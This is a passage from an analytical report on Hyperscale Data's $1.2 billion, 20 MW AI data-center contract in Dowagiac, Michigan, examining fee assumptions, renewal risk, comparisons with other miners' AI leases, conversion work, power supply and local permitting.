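With a flat fee, the initial term would bring in $600 million and each five-year extension another $300 million.

A fee that stays flat for twenty years would be unusual. TRG Datacenters (2024), another data center operator, raises its customers' base monthly charges every January by at least 3.5% under its standard terms, and by more if inflation or its power costs rise faster. Hyperscale Data's summary of the contract gives no rate of increase, so any rate is an assumption. At 3% a year, the fee would have to start well below $60 million for the twenty-year total to stay at $1.2 billion:

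**First-year fee = $1.2 billion × 0.03 / (1.03²⁰ − 1) ≈ $45 million**

The fee would then reach about $78 million in the twentieth year. By this calculation, the initial term brings in about $512 million and the extensions about $688 million, or 57% of the total. At TRG's minimum of 3.5%, the initial term brings in about $498 million. When the total is fixed, a steeper yearly increase puts more of the money in the years the customer has not agreed to.

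If the company counted the customer's one-time fit-out payments in the $1.2 billion, more of the total would instead arrive at the start. Including the $5 million up-front charge would raise the initial term's share of a flat-fee total by only $2.5 million, but the company has not disclosed the size of the other payments. The $5.6 million security deposit is not revenue unless the customer defaults and Alliance keeps it.

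### Allowing for the chance that the customer leaves

The $1.2 billion is what the contract would bring in if both extensions were certain. If *p* is the chance that the customer takes the first extension, and *q* is the chance that it takes the second after taking the first, the expected revenue with flat fees is:

**Expected revenue = 600 + 300*p* + 300*pq* (in millions of dollars)**

Suppose the customer has a 50% chance of taking the first extension and, if it does, a 50% chance of taking the second. Alliance then has a 50% chance of receiving $600 million over ten years, a 25% chance of $900 million over fifteen and a 25% chance of $1.2 billion over twenty. The average, weighted by those chances, is $825 million, or about $764 million with the 3% increases.

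The 50% is only an example, and outsiders have little to base a forecast on while the customer is unnamed. But expecting the full $1.2 billion would require near certainty that the customer will take both extensions. Even if the customer had an 80% chance of taking each one, the expected revenue would be about $1.03 billion.

### What the later years are worth today

A dollar that arrives in 2040 is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return or pay off debt in the meantime. Investors account for this by discounting, which at 10% a year means dividing a payment due in *n* years by 1.1 to the power *n*. If the customer pays at the end of each year, the $60 million for the eleventh year is worth about $21 million at the start of the contract, and the $60 million for the twentieth year is worth about $9 million.

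These results are calculations from the company's $1.2 billion total:

| Part of the contract | Flat fee | Fee rising 3% a year | Flat fee, discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial term (years 1–10) | $600 million | $512 million | $369 million |
| First extension (years 11–15) | $300 million | $319 million | $88 million |
| Second extension (years 16–20) | $300 million | $369 million | $54 million |
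| Total | $1,200 million | $1,200 million | $511 million |

With a flat fee, the extensions make up half of the $1.2 billion headline figure but only about 28% of its present value. If the fee rises by 3% a year, the present value falls to about $467 million, and the extensions account for about 34% of it. An investor who discounts future payments therefore has less reason to worry about the extensions, but the total is also less than half the headline figure.

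A 10% discount rate may be too low for Hyperscale Data. One class of its preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary shares, has a dividend rate of 13%. Discounted at 13%, the flat fee is worth about $326 million over ten years and $421 million over twenty. A landlord with a large, profitable tenant could justify a lower rate, because lenders would see less risk in the rent.

The revenue from the flat-fee contract is worth about $426 million before costs, if we discount it at 10% and give each extension a 50% chance.

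### What would make the customer stay or go

When the initial term ends, in December 2036 at the earliest, the customer would compare the Dowagiac fee with the cost of similar space elsewhere. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a ten-year deal for a 60 MW site, or about $1.7 million per MW per year. If the customer were paying $3 million per MW in 2036 and could rent space elsewhere for $1.7 million, moving its 20 MW would save it about $27 million a year. Alliance might cut its price to keep the customer, or the renewal price might follow the market, as TRG's price does when a customer stays on month to month. Either way, the extensions could bring in much less than $600 million.

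Moving is expensive, mainly because computers earn nothing while switched off. QumulusAI, another neocloud, expects $300 million in annualized revenue from 18 MW, according to Barchart's *QumulusAI Issues Fiscal Year 2026 Guidance*. At that rate, 20 MW of computers would earn about $28 million a month, so one month offline would cancel out a year's savings on rent. QumulusAI's figure is a forecast and is higher than TheEnergyMag's estimates of what such companies earned in 2026. On those estimates, about two months offline would cancel out the savings.

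The cost of moving protects Alliance less if the customer is about to replace its computers anyway. The customer could install the new ones in another building and run the old ones in Dowagiac until the contract ended, without losing any time. AI chips are unlikely to stay competitive for ten years, so the customer will probably replace its computers at least once during the initial term. If it does so in 2034, it will still have fairly new equipment in the building when it has to decide, which is a good reason to extend. Leaving would be much easier if the next replacement is due in 2037.

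Newer chips may also need more cooling than the building can provide. Most neoclouds now use liquid-cooled racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts each, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). The cooling for the seven racks that a cloud company took in Dowagiac in 2025 could handle only about 80 kilowatts per rack, according to The Fly's *Hyperscale Data unit signs pact in support of AI implementation*. Alliance is building new infrastructure for the larger customer, but equipment designed in 2026 may be just as outdated by 2036. Running newer chips would then require another refit, and if Alliance had to pay for it, the cost would reduce its profit from the extensions. Alternatively, the customer could keep using the building for older chips and less demanding work if the price were low enough.

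The customer also has to survive until 2036. If it had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Even if it then had an 80% chance of extending, the overall chance of a first extension would be about 48%. Neoclouds can be fragile because they buy costly chips and, as Activant notes, run on thin margins.

If the customer declined to extend, Alliance could look for another. If the space stood empty for a year and then rented for nine years at the price of the Texas deal, Alliance would collect about $300 million, half of what the flat-fee estimate assumes for the two extensions. That money would come from a different contract and would not count toward the $1.2 billion, but the building would still have value.

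### Why the $600 million is neither profit nor guaranteed

Alliance has to pay for the conversion out of its revenue. Hyperscale Data puts the cost of building, equipping and commissioning the 20 MW at $122.1 million, according to CoinLab's *Hyperscale warns of funding gap with $74.8M AI spending ahead* (2026). That is about two years of the average fee. If the fee has to cover electricity too, at roughly $11 million a year, about $368 million of the initial term's $600 million is left. That falls to about $280 million if the fee starts lower and rises by 3% a year. The customer's one-time payments may cover some of the building cost, but Alliance also has to pay for staff, repairs, insurance, taxes and interest.

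In August 2026, Hyperscale Data forecast 2027 revenue of $300 million to $350 million for the whole group, but adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) of only $60 million to $80 million. EBITDA leaves out interest on the money borrowed for a data center and the gradual loss of value of the building and equipment, which are among a landlord's largest costs. The forecast also covers hotels, lending and other businesses, so the profit margin in Dowagiac can't be calculated from it.

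The initial term is more certain than the extensions, but Alliance still has to finish the building work. As of 31 October, Hyperscale Data still expected to spend $74.8 million on the conversion by March 2027. CoinLab also reports that the company warned in November that its cash and available funding would not cover its needs for the next twelve months. If Alliance completed only the first 10 MW and the customer kept it, the initial term would bring in about $300 million, assuming a flat fee. If the customer used its right to terminate over unfinished work, Alliance could lose nearly all of the revenue.

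The customer might also stop paying after it moves in. If it has the same 5% chance of failing at the end of each year, the expected revenue from the initial term falls from $600 million to about $482 million, not counting anything Alliance recovers from the customer or earns from a replacement. The 5% is again only an example, and the real risk could be much higher or lower because the customer's finances are unknown.

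### What the $3 billion figure assumes

The company's larger estimate of $3 billion assumes that the customer takes the extra 32 MW within two years and uses both extensions. The customer has committed only to the initial term for the first 20 MW, which makes up $600 million of that total, or 20%, if the fee is flat.

At $3 million per MW per year, the extra 32 MW would bring in $96 million a year. The $1.8 billion it adds to the estimate therefore equals almost nineteen years of fees. This would make sense if the extra capacity opened a little over a year after the first 20 MW and both contracts ended together. The company's figures are too rounded to confirm that, and it may have used a different fee.

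Suppose instead that the 32 MW opened exactly two years into the contract, at the same flat fee, and ended with the rest. These are the calculated totals:

| What the customer takes | Total revenue |
|---|---|
| 20 MW, no extensions | $600 million |
| 20 MW, both extensions | $1.2 billion |
| 52 MW, no extensions | $1.37 billion |
| 52 MW, both extensions | $2.93 billion |

At a 10% discount rate, the largest of these totals is worth about $1.16 billion, slightly less than the undiscounted headline figure for the first 20 MW alone.

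If the expansion and each extension had an independent 50% chance, the customer would have a one-in-eight chance of taking all three. The chances are probably not independent, because a customer that expands is likely to be doing well and to have more equipment on the site, so it would be more likely to extend. But the expansion also depends on the utility. If the larger grid connection were not ready until early 2030, the 32 MW would have less than seventeen years before the end of 2046 and would bring in about $1.6 billion at most.

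### Why did the estimates rise in nine days?

On 15 June, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it was negotiating the deal and valued the 20 MW at more than $1.0 billion over twenty years. It estimated $2.5 billion with the expansion. On 24 June, the day after the signing, the company raised these figures to $1.2 billion and $3 billion.

Both estimates rose by 20%, although the first 20 MW and the twenty-year period stayed the same. The average fee implied by the smaller estimate rose from $2.5 million to $3 million per MW per year. Hyperscale Data did not explain the increase in the 24 June filing or when it repeated the new figures on 29 June and 2 September.

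The simplest explanation is that Alliance negotiated a higher fee in the final days. Rounding may also explain some of the increase, since "in excess of $1.0 billion" could describe a figure well above $1.0 billion. However, the matching 20% increases suggest the company changed an assumption behind both estimates.

That assumption may not have been the opening fee. If the June 15 estimate used a flat fee of $50 million a year, adding annual increases of about 1.9% would have brought the twenty-year total to $1.2 billion. The customer would pay no more in the first year, and most of the additional revenue would come during the extensions. The company may instead have begun to count electricity charges as revenue. The increase in the estimate averages $10 million a year over the twenty years, close to the $11 million a year that electricity for the 20 MW might cost. In that case, Alliance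 would pass most of the increase on to the utility.

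## How does the deal compare with other miners' AI contracts?

Hyperscale Data's estimate of about $3 million per MW per year is higher than the rates in six AI contracts that larger bitcoin miners announced in 2026, which range from about $1.2 million to $2.4 million. If the Dowagiac fee includes electricity, the gap with the highest of those rates nearly disappears. Hyperscale Data's customer has also provided very little security for its future payments, which matters to anyone lending against the rent.

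### Six contracts from 2026

The rates in the table come from dividing each contract's announced value by its length and its critical IT capacity:

**Rate = contract value / (years × MW)**

For CleanSpark's lease in Georgia, that is $6.6 billion / (20 × 175), or $1.89 million. For Bitdeer's in Norway, it is $4.7 billion / (16 × 121), or $2.43 million.

| Landlord and site | MW | Committed term | Headline value | Counts extensions? | Per MW per year | Tenant | Guarantee or deposit |
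|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | 25 | 10 years | $311 million | No | $1.24 million | AMD, a chipmaker | None known |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas | 352 | 15 years | $9.8 billion | No | $1.86 million | Unnamed company with a high credit rating | None known |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville, Georgia | 175 | 20 years | $6.6 billion | No | $1.89 million | Unnamed technology company with a high credit rating | None known |
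| Riot, Corsicana, Texas | 910 | 15 years | $28 billion | No | $2.05 million | Unnamed AI lab | None known |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | 191 | 20 years | $9.1 billion | No | $2.38 million | AI lab | None known |
| Bitdeer, Tydal, Norway | 121 | 16 years, with a free exit at 10 | $4.7 billion | No | $2.43 million | Volta, a neocloud | $1.3 billion in letters of credit, planned |
| Hyperscale Data, Dowagiac, Michigan | 20 | 10 years | $1.2 billion | Yes, both | $3.00 million | Unnamed neocloud | $5.6 million in cash |

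Davis Polk, CleanSpark's law firm, gives the size and term of the company's lease in *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*. Hut 8 (2026) published its own figures. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* covers Riot's larger Rockdale lease, and Barchart names the tenant as Anthropic. Bitcoin Magazine gives the AMD terms. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 covers Corsicana in *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), an account of Riot's press release, and says the tenant is the same lab as at Rockdale.

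Hyperscale Data included extensions in its headline figure, while the other landlords announced their totals with extensions separately. Hut 8's lease could bring in $25.1 billion if the tenant renews three times, and CleanSpark's could bring in $11.6 billion if its tenant renews twice.

Bitdeer (2026) counts all sixteen years of Volta's committed term in its $4.7 billion total, although Volta can leave after ten without paying a fee. With the lease's 3% annual increases, the first ten years bring in about $2.7 billion, or 57% of the total. Hyperscale Data also counts years in which its customer would be free to leave. Bitdeer disclosed Volta's exit right in its announcement, but Hyperscale Data has not said whether its customer can also leave before the committed term ends.

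Rights to more capacity are common too. AMD received an option on another 75 MW at Rockdale and a right of first refusal on 100 MW more. CleanSpark's tenant has exclusivity over 885 MW in Texas, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). Hyperscale Data's $3 billion estimate includes this kind of capacity, but the values in the table do not. Tenants sometimes use these rights. By the summer, AMD had doubled its commitment to 50 MW, and Riot was building the second half, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*.

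### Who pays the running costs

Two leases with the same rent can leave the landlord with quite different amounts, depending on who pays the property's running costs. CleanSpark, Hut 8 and Riot (at its Corsicana site) use triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays most of those costs on top of rent. TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* (2026) lists taxes, insurance and maintenance among the costs that CleanSpark's tenant will generally cover.

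Riot expects to keep about 99% of the Corsicana rent as net operating income, which is rent minus the property's running costs, before interest, depreciation and head-office expenses. The tenant owes rent on all 910 MW however much it uses.

Bitdeer's lease is "modified gross", meaning the landlord pays some of the running costs. Bitdeer expects to keep about 90% of the rent, and Volta reimburses the full cost of electricity. At Rockdale, Riot expects to keep 80% to 90% of what the AI lab pays. After running costs, Bitdeer would have about $2.2 million per MW per year and Riot about $2.0 million at Corsicana, so those two contracts are closer than their headline rates suggest.

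If Hyperscale Data's fee includes electricity and the company pays the average price that miners pay for power, about $0.55 million per MW per year would go to the utility, leaving $2.45 million, almost exactly Bitdeer's rate.

Electricity cannot explain the whole difference from the triple-net leases. Even if Alliance also paid other running costs as high as Bitdeer's, about $0.24 million per MW per year, it would keep about $2.2 million per MW, about 17% more than CleanSpark's rent.

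### Do later fee increases explain the gap?

An average over twenty years includes more annual increases than an average over ten or fifteen, so a long contract can look expensive even if it starts at the same fee. Most of the landlords do not publish their rate of increase, but their totals give it away. Hut 8's three renewals would last fifteen years, as long as the base term, and bring in $15.3 billion compared with $9.8 billion. If the fee keeps rising at one steady rate throughout, that rate is:

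**(15.3 / 9.8)^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 3.0% a year**

Similar calculations for CleanSpark and the three Riot leases give between 2.7% and 3.1%. The result for Bitdeer is 2.9%, close to the 3% it has disclosed, which gives some support to the method. Increases of about 3% seem normal for these contracts, so it is reasonable to try the same rate on Dowagiac.

If fees rise 3% a year, Hyperscale Data's estimate implies about $2.23 million per MW in the first year, and Bitdeer's contract implies about $1.93 million. This narrows the gap from 24% to 16%. If Hyperscale Data started at Bitdeer's fee, its fee would have to rise about 4.4% a year to reach $1.2 billion over twenty years, faster than in any of the other contracts.

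A 20 MW contract at Bitdeer's starting fee, rising 3% a year, would bring in about $1.04 billion over twenty years. Hyperscale Data's estimate is high compared with Bitdeer's contract, but not wildly so. It is much harder to reconcile with CleanSpark's, because Hyperscale Data's average rate is 59% higher. Both averages cover twenty years, so annual increases at the same rate would not explain the difference.

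### Do small sites charge more?

A small landlord has to spread the cost of engineers and security staff over fewer megawatts, so it may need a higher fee. But the small contracts in the table don't have clearly higher rates. AMD's 25 MW contract with Riot is the closest in size to Dowagiac and has the lowest rate. Its rent has arrived as expected. Riot recorded about $7.7 million of base rent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 品傳媒, which is almost exactly a quarter of the contract's yearly average.

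AMD's space was cheaper to prepare. Riot estimated the conversion at $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per MW, compared with about $6.1 million per MW in Dowagiac. Riot expects the space to produce roughly $25 million a year in net operating income, a return of 28%. To earn the same return on its $122.1 million conversion, Hyperscale Data would need about $34 million a year after running costs, or $1.7 million per MW. Hyperscale Data's higher conversion cost could therefore justify a higher rent than AMD's, but not one near $3 million.

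WhiteFiber's December 2025 deal with Nscale may be a better comparison, because Nscale is also a neocloud. WhiteFiber, a small data center company, agreed to provide 40 MW for ten years for about $865 million (CoinDesk, 2025), or $2.16 million per MW per year. With 3% increases, Hyperscale Data's deal would average $2.56 million per MW per year over its first ten years, about 18% more.

The customer may also be paying for speed. Hyperscale Data promised its first 10 MW within three months, while CleanSpark's tenant has to wait until at least October 2027. A neocloud with chips on order and nowhere to install them might accept a high fee for early space. AMD's deal with Riot again fits this explanation poorly, since Riot delivered the first 25 MW by May 2026 at the lowest rate of all.

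### A riskier tenant, or an optimistic estimate

Landlords can also charge more when they are less sure a tenant will pay. The two tenants described as "high-investment-grade", meaning rating agencies consider them very unlikely to default, pay about $1.9 million per MW per year, less than the AI lab and Volta. The difference may reflect this risk, but the safer tenants also pay more of the running costs, and six contracts are too few to separate the two effects.

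A modest risk of the tenant failing could explain the Dowagiac rate. If a tenant had a 5% chance of failing each year, the landlord would have to charge about 24% more over ten years to expect the same revenue, so a rent of $2.4 million from a safe tenant would become about $3 million. If this is the explanation, the extra rent only makes up for payments that may never arrive, and Hyperscale Data's contract is worth no more than one at $2.4 million with a safe tenant.

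The estimate may also be too high. Bitdeer defines its contract value as the payments scheduled in the agreement and publishes the average price, about $202 per kilowatt per month. Hyperscale Data has published neither a definition nor a price, and the $250 implied by its total may rest on an assumed fee for the ten years of extensions. If that fee is too high, the rate in the initial term could be well below $3 million per megawatt per year.

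Electricity seems the most likely of these explanations to matter, because it is large enough to explain the whole gap with Bitdeer even if nothing about the customer is unusual. But more than one could apply, and knowing the first year's fee would rule out several of them.

### Why lenders look at the tenant

A miner that converts a site usually needs to borrow before the tenant pays any rent. The lender expects that rent to repay the loan, so it has to judge the tenant's ability to pay as well as the miner's. The tenant's ability to pay matters even more with a non-recourse loan, because the lender can claim the project's assets and income but not the parent company's other property.

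Riot plans to finance most of Corsicana this way. It expects construction to cost about $6 million per MW. Riot will contribute $2 million of that, and non-recourse loans that the tenant repays in stages will cover the rest. If the loans are not available, the tenant has to fund that share and recover the money through credits against its rent, so a project can continue without lenders if its tenant has enough cash.

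Neoclouds are often too young or too indebted to reassure lenders on their own, so landlords look for a stronger company to back their leases. When Cipher Mining, now Cipher Digital, leased 168 MW at its Barber Lake site in Texas to the start-up Fluidstack in September 2025, Google agreed to cover $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations. According to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*, Google's commitment was meant to support the project's debt financing. It covered nearly half the value of the original ten-year contract, which was about $3 billion.

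Bitdeer's letters of credit serve the same purpose. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its customer does not. Affiliates of J.P. Morgan and another large financial institution are to arrange about $1.3 billion of them for Volta, so a lender to Bitdeer could rely on banks for that amount even if Volta failed. The letters were still subject to conditions when Bitdeer announced the lease in August, but Bitdeer can terminate the agreement if Volta misses certain milestones for providing them.

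The planned $1.3 billion equals more than four years of Volta's average payments, and 2.6 times the roughly $500 million that Bitdeer still had to spend on the site. Hyperscale Data's $5.6 million deposit would cover less than 5% of the conversion cost. Cash in hand has the advantage that Alliance doesn't have to claim it from anyone, but the deposit covers only about 1% of the rent from the first ten years, while Bitdeer's letters and Google's promise each cover about half. Matching that share in Dowagiac would take roughly $240 million to $290 million.

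Like Hyperscale Data, CleanSpark and Hut 8 have kept tenants' names secret, but both told investors that their tenants have high credit ratings. Hyperscale Data has not said this about its customer, and a lender would probably want to see the customer's accounts, or a guarantee from a financially stronger party, before relying on the rent. WhiteFiber was in a similar position with Nscale. It had put about $150 million of its own money into the site and was considering ways to strengthen the credit behind the deal while it negotiated a loan.

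### From signing to the first rent

Cipher's leases show how long a miner can wait for income after signing. *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner* (Weiss, 2025) reported the Barber Lake agreement on 25 September 2025. Cipher recorded its first AI lease revenue in the third quarter of 2026, from another site, Black Pearl (NewsBTC, *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape*, 2026). Barber Lake's first data halls were due in the fourth quarter, more than a year after the announcement, with the rest following into early 2027.

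By then Cipher had extended the Barber Lake lease to twenty years and raised the site's contracted revenue to $9.1 billion. If the capacity were still 168 MW, the rate would be about $2.7 million per MW per year, the closest of any to Hyperscale Data's. But the new total may include space that Cipher added after the original deal, which would make the rate lower.

The larger contract added little to Cipher's revenue in the meantime. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $26.7 million, including $20.8 million from mining. Leases therefore brought in at most $5.9 million, far less than the roughly $51 million drop in mining revenue from a year earlier.

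Small conversions can go faster. Riot began delivering AMD's 25 MW in January 2026, finished on time in May, and recorded $4.9 million of lease revenue in the second quarter. Hyperscale Data's original plan, 20 MW within 180 days of signing, was ambitious but comparable to what Riot had just done. If the first 10 MW opens in mid-December, Alliance will have taken just under six months to deliver less than half of Riot's 25 MW.

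## What must be built before the AI tenant can move in?

Alliance already has a building, a grid connection and transformers in Dowagiac. It still has to add new cooling, wiring for much denser computers, fast network links and probably backup power, and then show that everything keeps running when a part fails. It missed the first target date, 21 September 2026, and in early November it was aiming to open the first 10 MW in mid-December. The customer may take another 32 MW later, but the site does not have the power to supply it.

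### From a mining hall to an AI hall

A mining hall and an AI hall both take high-voltage power from the grid, step it down with transformers and distribute it to the machines. This power supply is the part of a former mine that AI companies want most, because a utility can take years to bring tens of megawatts to a new site.

The building also has plenty of room. The customer's 20 MW would supply 200 racks at 100 kilowatts each, or 500 at about 40 kilowatts each, like the racks a cloud company took there in 2025. In May, before it signed the contract, Hyperscale Data planned to use more than 100,000 of the building's 617,000 square feet for AI and robotics, according to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data’s Michigan AI Data Center Doubles its Land Holdings*.

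Much of the new equipment is there to prevent interruptions. A miner that loses power for an hour loses an hour's income. When thousands of AI chips work on one calculation, a power cut can also erase all the work done since the last saved copy.

Data centers usually rely on batteries and generators during power outages. The batteries take over at once and carry the load for a few minutes while diesel or gas generators start. To back up the customer's full 20 MW, including cooling, Alliance might need eleven generators of 2.5 MW each and at least one spare. On diesel, they would burn roughly 1,800 gallons an hour. Some customers accept less backup for computers that only train AI models, since training can resume from a saved copy. Hyperscale Data has not said how much backup this customer asked for.

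The cooling has to change as well. Fans cooled the miners with outside air from the open wall, but air struggles to remove the heat from a rack that draws 100 kilowatts. Operators of such racks pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to a second loop of pipes, which carries it to coolers outside the building. The amount of water that has to flow through that loop depends on how much the water warms up on the way:

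**Flow in liters per second = heat in kilowatts / (4.19 × temperature rise in °C)**

Cooling 20 MW of computers takes about 480 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10°C. The water can be recirculated, so the site would not use up that amount. Fans would have to move about 3,500 times that volume of air to remove the same heat at the same temperature rise. Dense racks overheat quickly when the flow stops, so the pumps need spares and their own backup power.

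Mining computers send and receive very little data, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. AI computers exchange huge amounts of data with each other through optical cables inside the hall. A colocation customer often installs these cables itself. The hall also needs high-capacity fiber to the outside world, preferably along two separate routes so that a single cut cannot disconnect it.

Before the handover, engineers have to test the power and cooling together. They connect load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as the computers would. Then they cut the grid supply and switch off pumps to see whether the backups take over. A fault at this stage can delay an opening by weeks even if all the equipment is in place.

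In June, Hyperscale Data listed its planned work as construction, electrical distribution, cooling, networking equipment and other improvements. Generators and batteries are not listed by name, although they could fall under electrical distribution. The company did not say which type of cooling it would install.

### Why 28 MW of miners leaves room for only 20 MW of AI

The site had 28 MW of IT capacity in 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Hyperscale Data completes Nvidia GPU cluster installation*, while its total supply was about 30 MW. Engineers divide the total power by the power that reaches the computers and call the result power usage effectiveness. For the miners, it was:

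**30 MW / 28 MW ≈ 1.07**

For AI, the company's own estimate implies a ratio of up to 1.3. With the same 30 MW from the grid, that leaves:

**30 MW / 1.3 ≈ 23 MW**

So extra cooling and electrical losses could take about 5 of the 28 MW. The other 3 MW are a reserve or go to other users of the building. The example below shows how the power might be divided. The AI column uses the company's upper ratio, but the split between cooling and losses is an assumption.

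| Use of the power | Mining | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 28 MW | 20 MW |
| Cooling on the hottest days | 1 MW | 4 MW |
| Electrical losses, lighting and other equipment | 1 MW | 2 MW |
| Left for other users and reserve | 0 MW | 4 MW |
| Total | 30 MW | 30 MW |

Outdoor coolers use the most electricity on the hottest days. Michigan is cool for much of the year, so the average ratio could be well below 1.3, but Alliance cannot promise the customer power that it would need for cooling in July.

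A cloud company already uses some of the remaining 4 MW. It took seven racks in January 2025 and can add five more, Data Center Dynamics reported. Twelve racks at 40 kilowatts each would need about 0.6 MW with cooling, and the company's three-year agreement should run until early 2028. The robotics business also needs electricity.

This leaves too little power for mining on the old scale. In mid-June the company thought it would probably end all mining in Michigan over several months to free up power, according to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data Negotiating to Bring $1B in Business to Michigan Campus*.

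### Has the first 10 MW opened?

As of 5 December, the mid-December target was still ahead, and the company does not appear to have announced an early handover.

A lack of electricity probably did not cause the delay. In July, Hyperscale Data told the Detroit television station WXYZ that roughly half of its mining equipment was already offline (*Neighbors say noise from Michigan data center is 24/7*). That would have freed about 14 of the 28 MW, and the first 10 MW of AI computers would need up to 13 MW with cooling. The free power may still have been in the wrong part of the building, and the company may have turned those machines off because mining paid so badly that summer. If they were still off at the end of August, the final shutdown cost the company only about half the mining income of a full site.

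Construction is a more likely cause. On 2 September, only 19 days before the customer was due to get its first 10 MW, the company reported progress on engineering design and equipment purchases. Large generators and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects high-power circuits, often take many months to arrive. A builder can save time by buying in-stock or factory-assembled equipment, but would still have had to install and test it in less than three weeks.

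Oladimeji wrote on 3 September that the 20 MW should be operational in the fourth quarter. The original target for the second half was 20 December, so this does not clearly indicate a delay. It suggests that the company still intended to finish both halves by the end of the year.

The company had promised to report monthly from July on construction milestones, spending and the balance of its development account. In its 17 September update, four days before the first target date, Hyperscale Data (2026) led with its investment of more than $70 million in Alliance and the Michigan facility. That total is a poor measure of how close the hall was to opening, because money spent on Alliance could include older work on the site, and a deposit on a generator counts as spending long before the generator arrives.

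The second 10 MW may also be late. The company's November figures include spending on the conversion up to March 2027, more than three months after the original completion date. Some of that could be final payments for finished work, so construction may end earlier.

It is unclear whether the customer has formally agreed to the December date. Around the beginning of September, the two sides decided together to end mining immediately. But the customer could have agreed to that without giving up any right to terminate over unfinished work. Hyperscale Data would normally have to report an important contract change to the SEC, but an informal understanding about a later opening might never become public.

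### Where would the power for another 32 MW come from?

If the customer takes all 52 MW, the site will need up to 68 MW of power from outside or from its own generators. It has 30 MW now, so it is up to 38 MW short.

The company plans to expand from 30 MW to 70 MW within 20 months and then add 270 MW by the third quarter of 2029, according to Inspenet's *Hyperscale Data to complete its 340 MW AI data center campus*. The sizes of these increases suggest that the first would come from natural gas generators at the site and the second from the grid. Oladimeji reports that the generators account for 40 MW of the 340 MW total, and the 2025 agreement in principle with the utility would raise the grid supply from 30 MW to 300 MW.

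| Step | Added power | Site total | Probable source | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing supply | – | 30 MW | Local utility | In place |
| First expansion | 40 MW | 70 MW | On-site natural gas | About mid-2027 |
| Second expansion | 270 MW | 340 MW | Local utility | Third quarter of 2029 |

The mid-2027 date is an estimate. The utility's work should take 44 months, so finishing it in the third quarter of 2029 would mean starting around the end of 2025. Twenty months from then is the summer of 2027.

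A total of 70 MW would be just enough for the customer's 52 MW, which may be how the company arrived at that number. That total also makes the gas plant much more important to the $3 billion estimate than the larger grid connection is. The customer's two-year window closes in June or December 2028, depending on which of the company's descriptions is right. If the gas plant takes 20 months, Alliance would have to start by late October 2026 to have the power by June 2028, or by about April 2027 to have it by December 2028. The customer could also commit within the window and wait for the power.

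Even if they were ready on time, 40 MW of gas generators would not reliably supply 40 MW, because generators need maintenance and sometimes break down. If the plant had four 10 MW units and one was out of service, the site would have 60 MW, 8 MW less than the customer might need on a hot day. Alliance would need spare generators or a larger grid connection, and it would still have almost no power left for the second AI company it hoped to sign in July.

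The plant also needs fuel. At a typical efficiency, a 40 MW plant running around the clock would burn more than 8 million cubic feet of gas a day, and the local pipeline may not have that much to spare. DatacenterDynamics reported in 2025 that the gas would come through an agreement with a natural gas provider, but did not name the provider or say whether the agreement was final.

The company has not named the utility either. Its executive chairman, Milton "Todd" Ault III, called it only "the local utility" when he announced the agreement in principle. The company does not appear to have announced that Alliance and the utility have signed the authorization that starts the 44 months. If they signed at the end of 2026, the work would finish around August 2030, a year later than planned and about 20 months after the later version of the customer's window closes.

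The plan for 340 MW is therefore weak evidence that the customer can get 52 MW. The gas plant could be ready in time, but only if Alliance secures the fuel, permits and money very soon.

### Local approvals and noise

In April 2026, Dowagiac's mayor, Patrick Bakeman, complained in an open letter that the company had neither applied for nor received the approvals its expansion needed. He gave it 45 days to submit plans, according to WCSY's *Data center expansion being planned in Dowagaic; mayor decries lack of specifics* (2026). On the last day, the company agreed to schedule a meeting. In July, WXYZ reported that city leaders said they had still received no applications for expansion permits.

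These complaints were about the expansion, so they are not evidence that Alliance lacks permits for the first 20 MW. Work inside an existing industrial building usually needs fewer approvals than a new power plant or substation. But the coolers for an AI hall stand outdoors, as generators often do, and a city may want to review where they go and how loud they are.

The council has not tried to stop the project. It rejected a petition for a moratorium on data center expansion and ordered a review of its industrial zoning rules, especially those on noise, according to ABC57's *Dowagiac City Council denies a petition for a Moratorium*. Bakeman still opposed a moratorium in July, arguing that cities generally use one when they have no rules for a problem and that Dowagiac already had a noise ordinance.

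It is also unclear where the company would build. In June it described its purchase of the neighboring forest, which brought its land to about 83 acres, as an expansion of the data center. Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale Data Inc. finalizes data center campus expansion in Dowagiac* (2026) notes that building there would probably mean clearing trees. But Watershed Voice reported that Horne told residents in July that the forest would stay as a buffer, and that he did not explain where else the data center would grow. If he keeps that promise, a gas plant and a larger substation will have to fit on the original 34.5 acres, much of which the building already covers.

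A gas plant would probably also need an air permit, and so might a large group of diesel generators. In July 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to drop a federal rule that makes states allow 30 days of public comment before they issue certain permits for smaller sources of pollution. Each state could then decide whether to invite public comment, according to Watershed Voice's *EPA proposal could reduce public input on some data center permits* (2026). It is not clear whether the change would apply in Dowagiac. Even if it did, Alliance would still need the permit.

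Noise could limit what Alliance can install even if it gets every permit. More than thirty homes stand on Louise Avenue, and the street is within 300 feet of the data center. Horne has promised a permanent sound wall on that side. The company also plans to close the open wall, but the new outdoor coolers will have fans of their own. For *n* identical fans that each produce *L* decibels at a neighbor's house, the combined level is:

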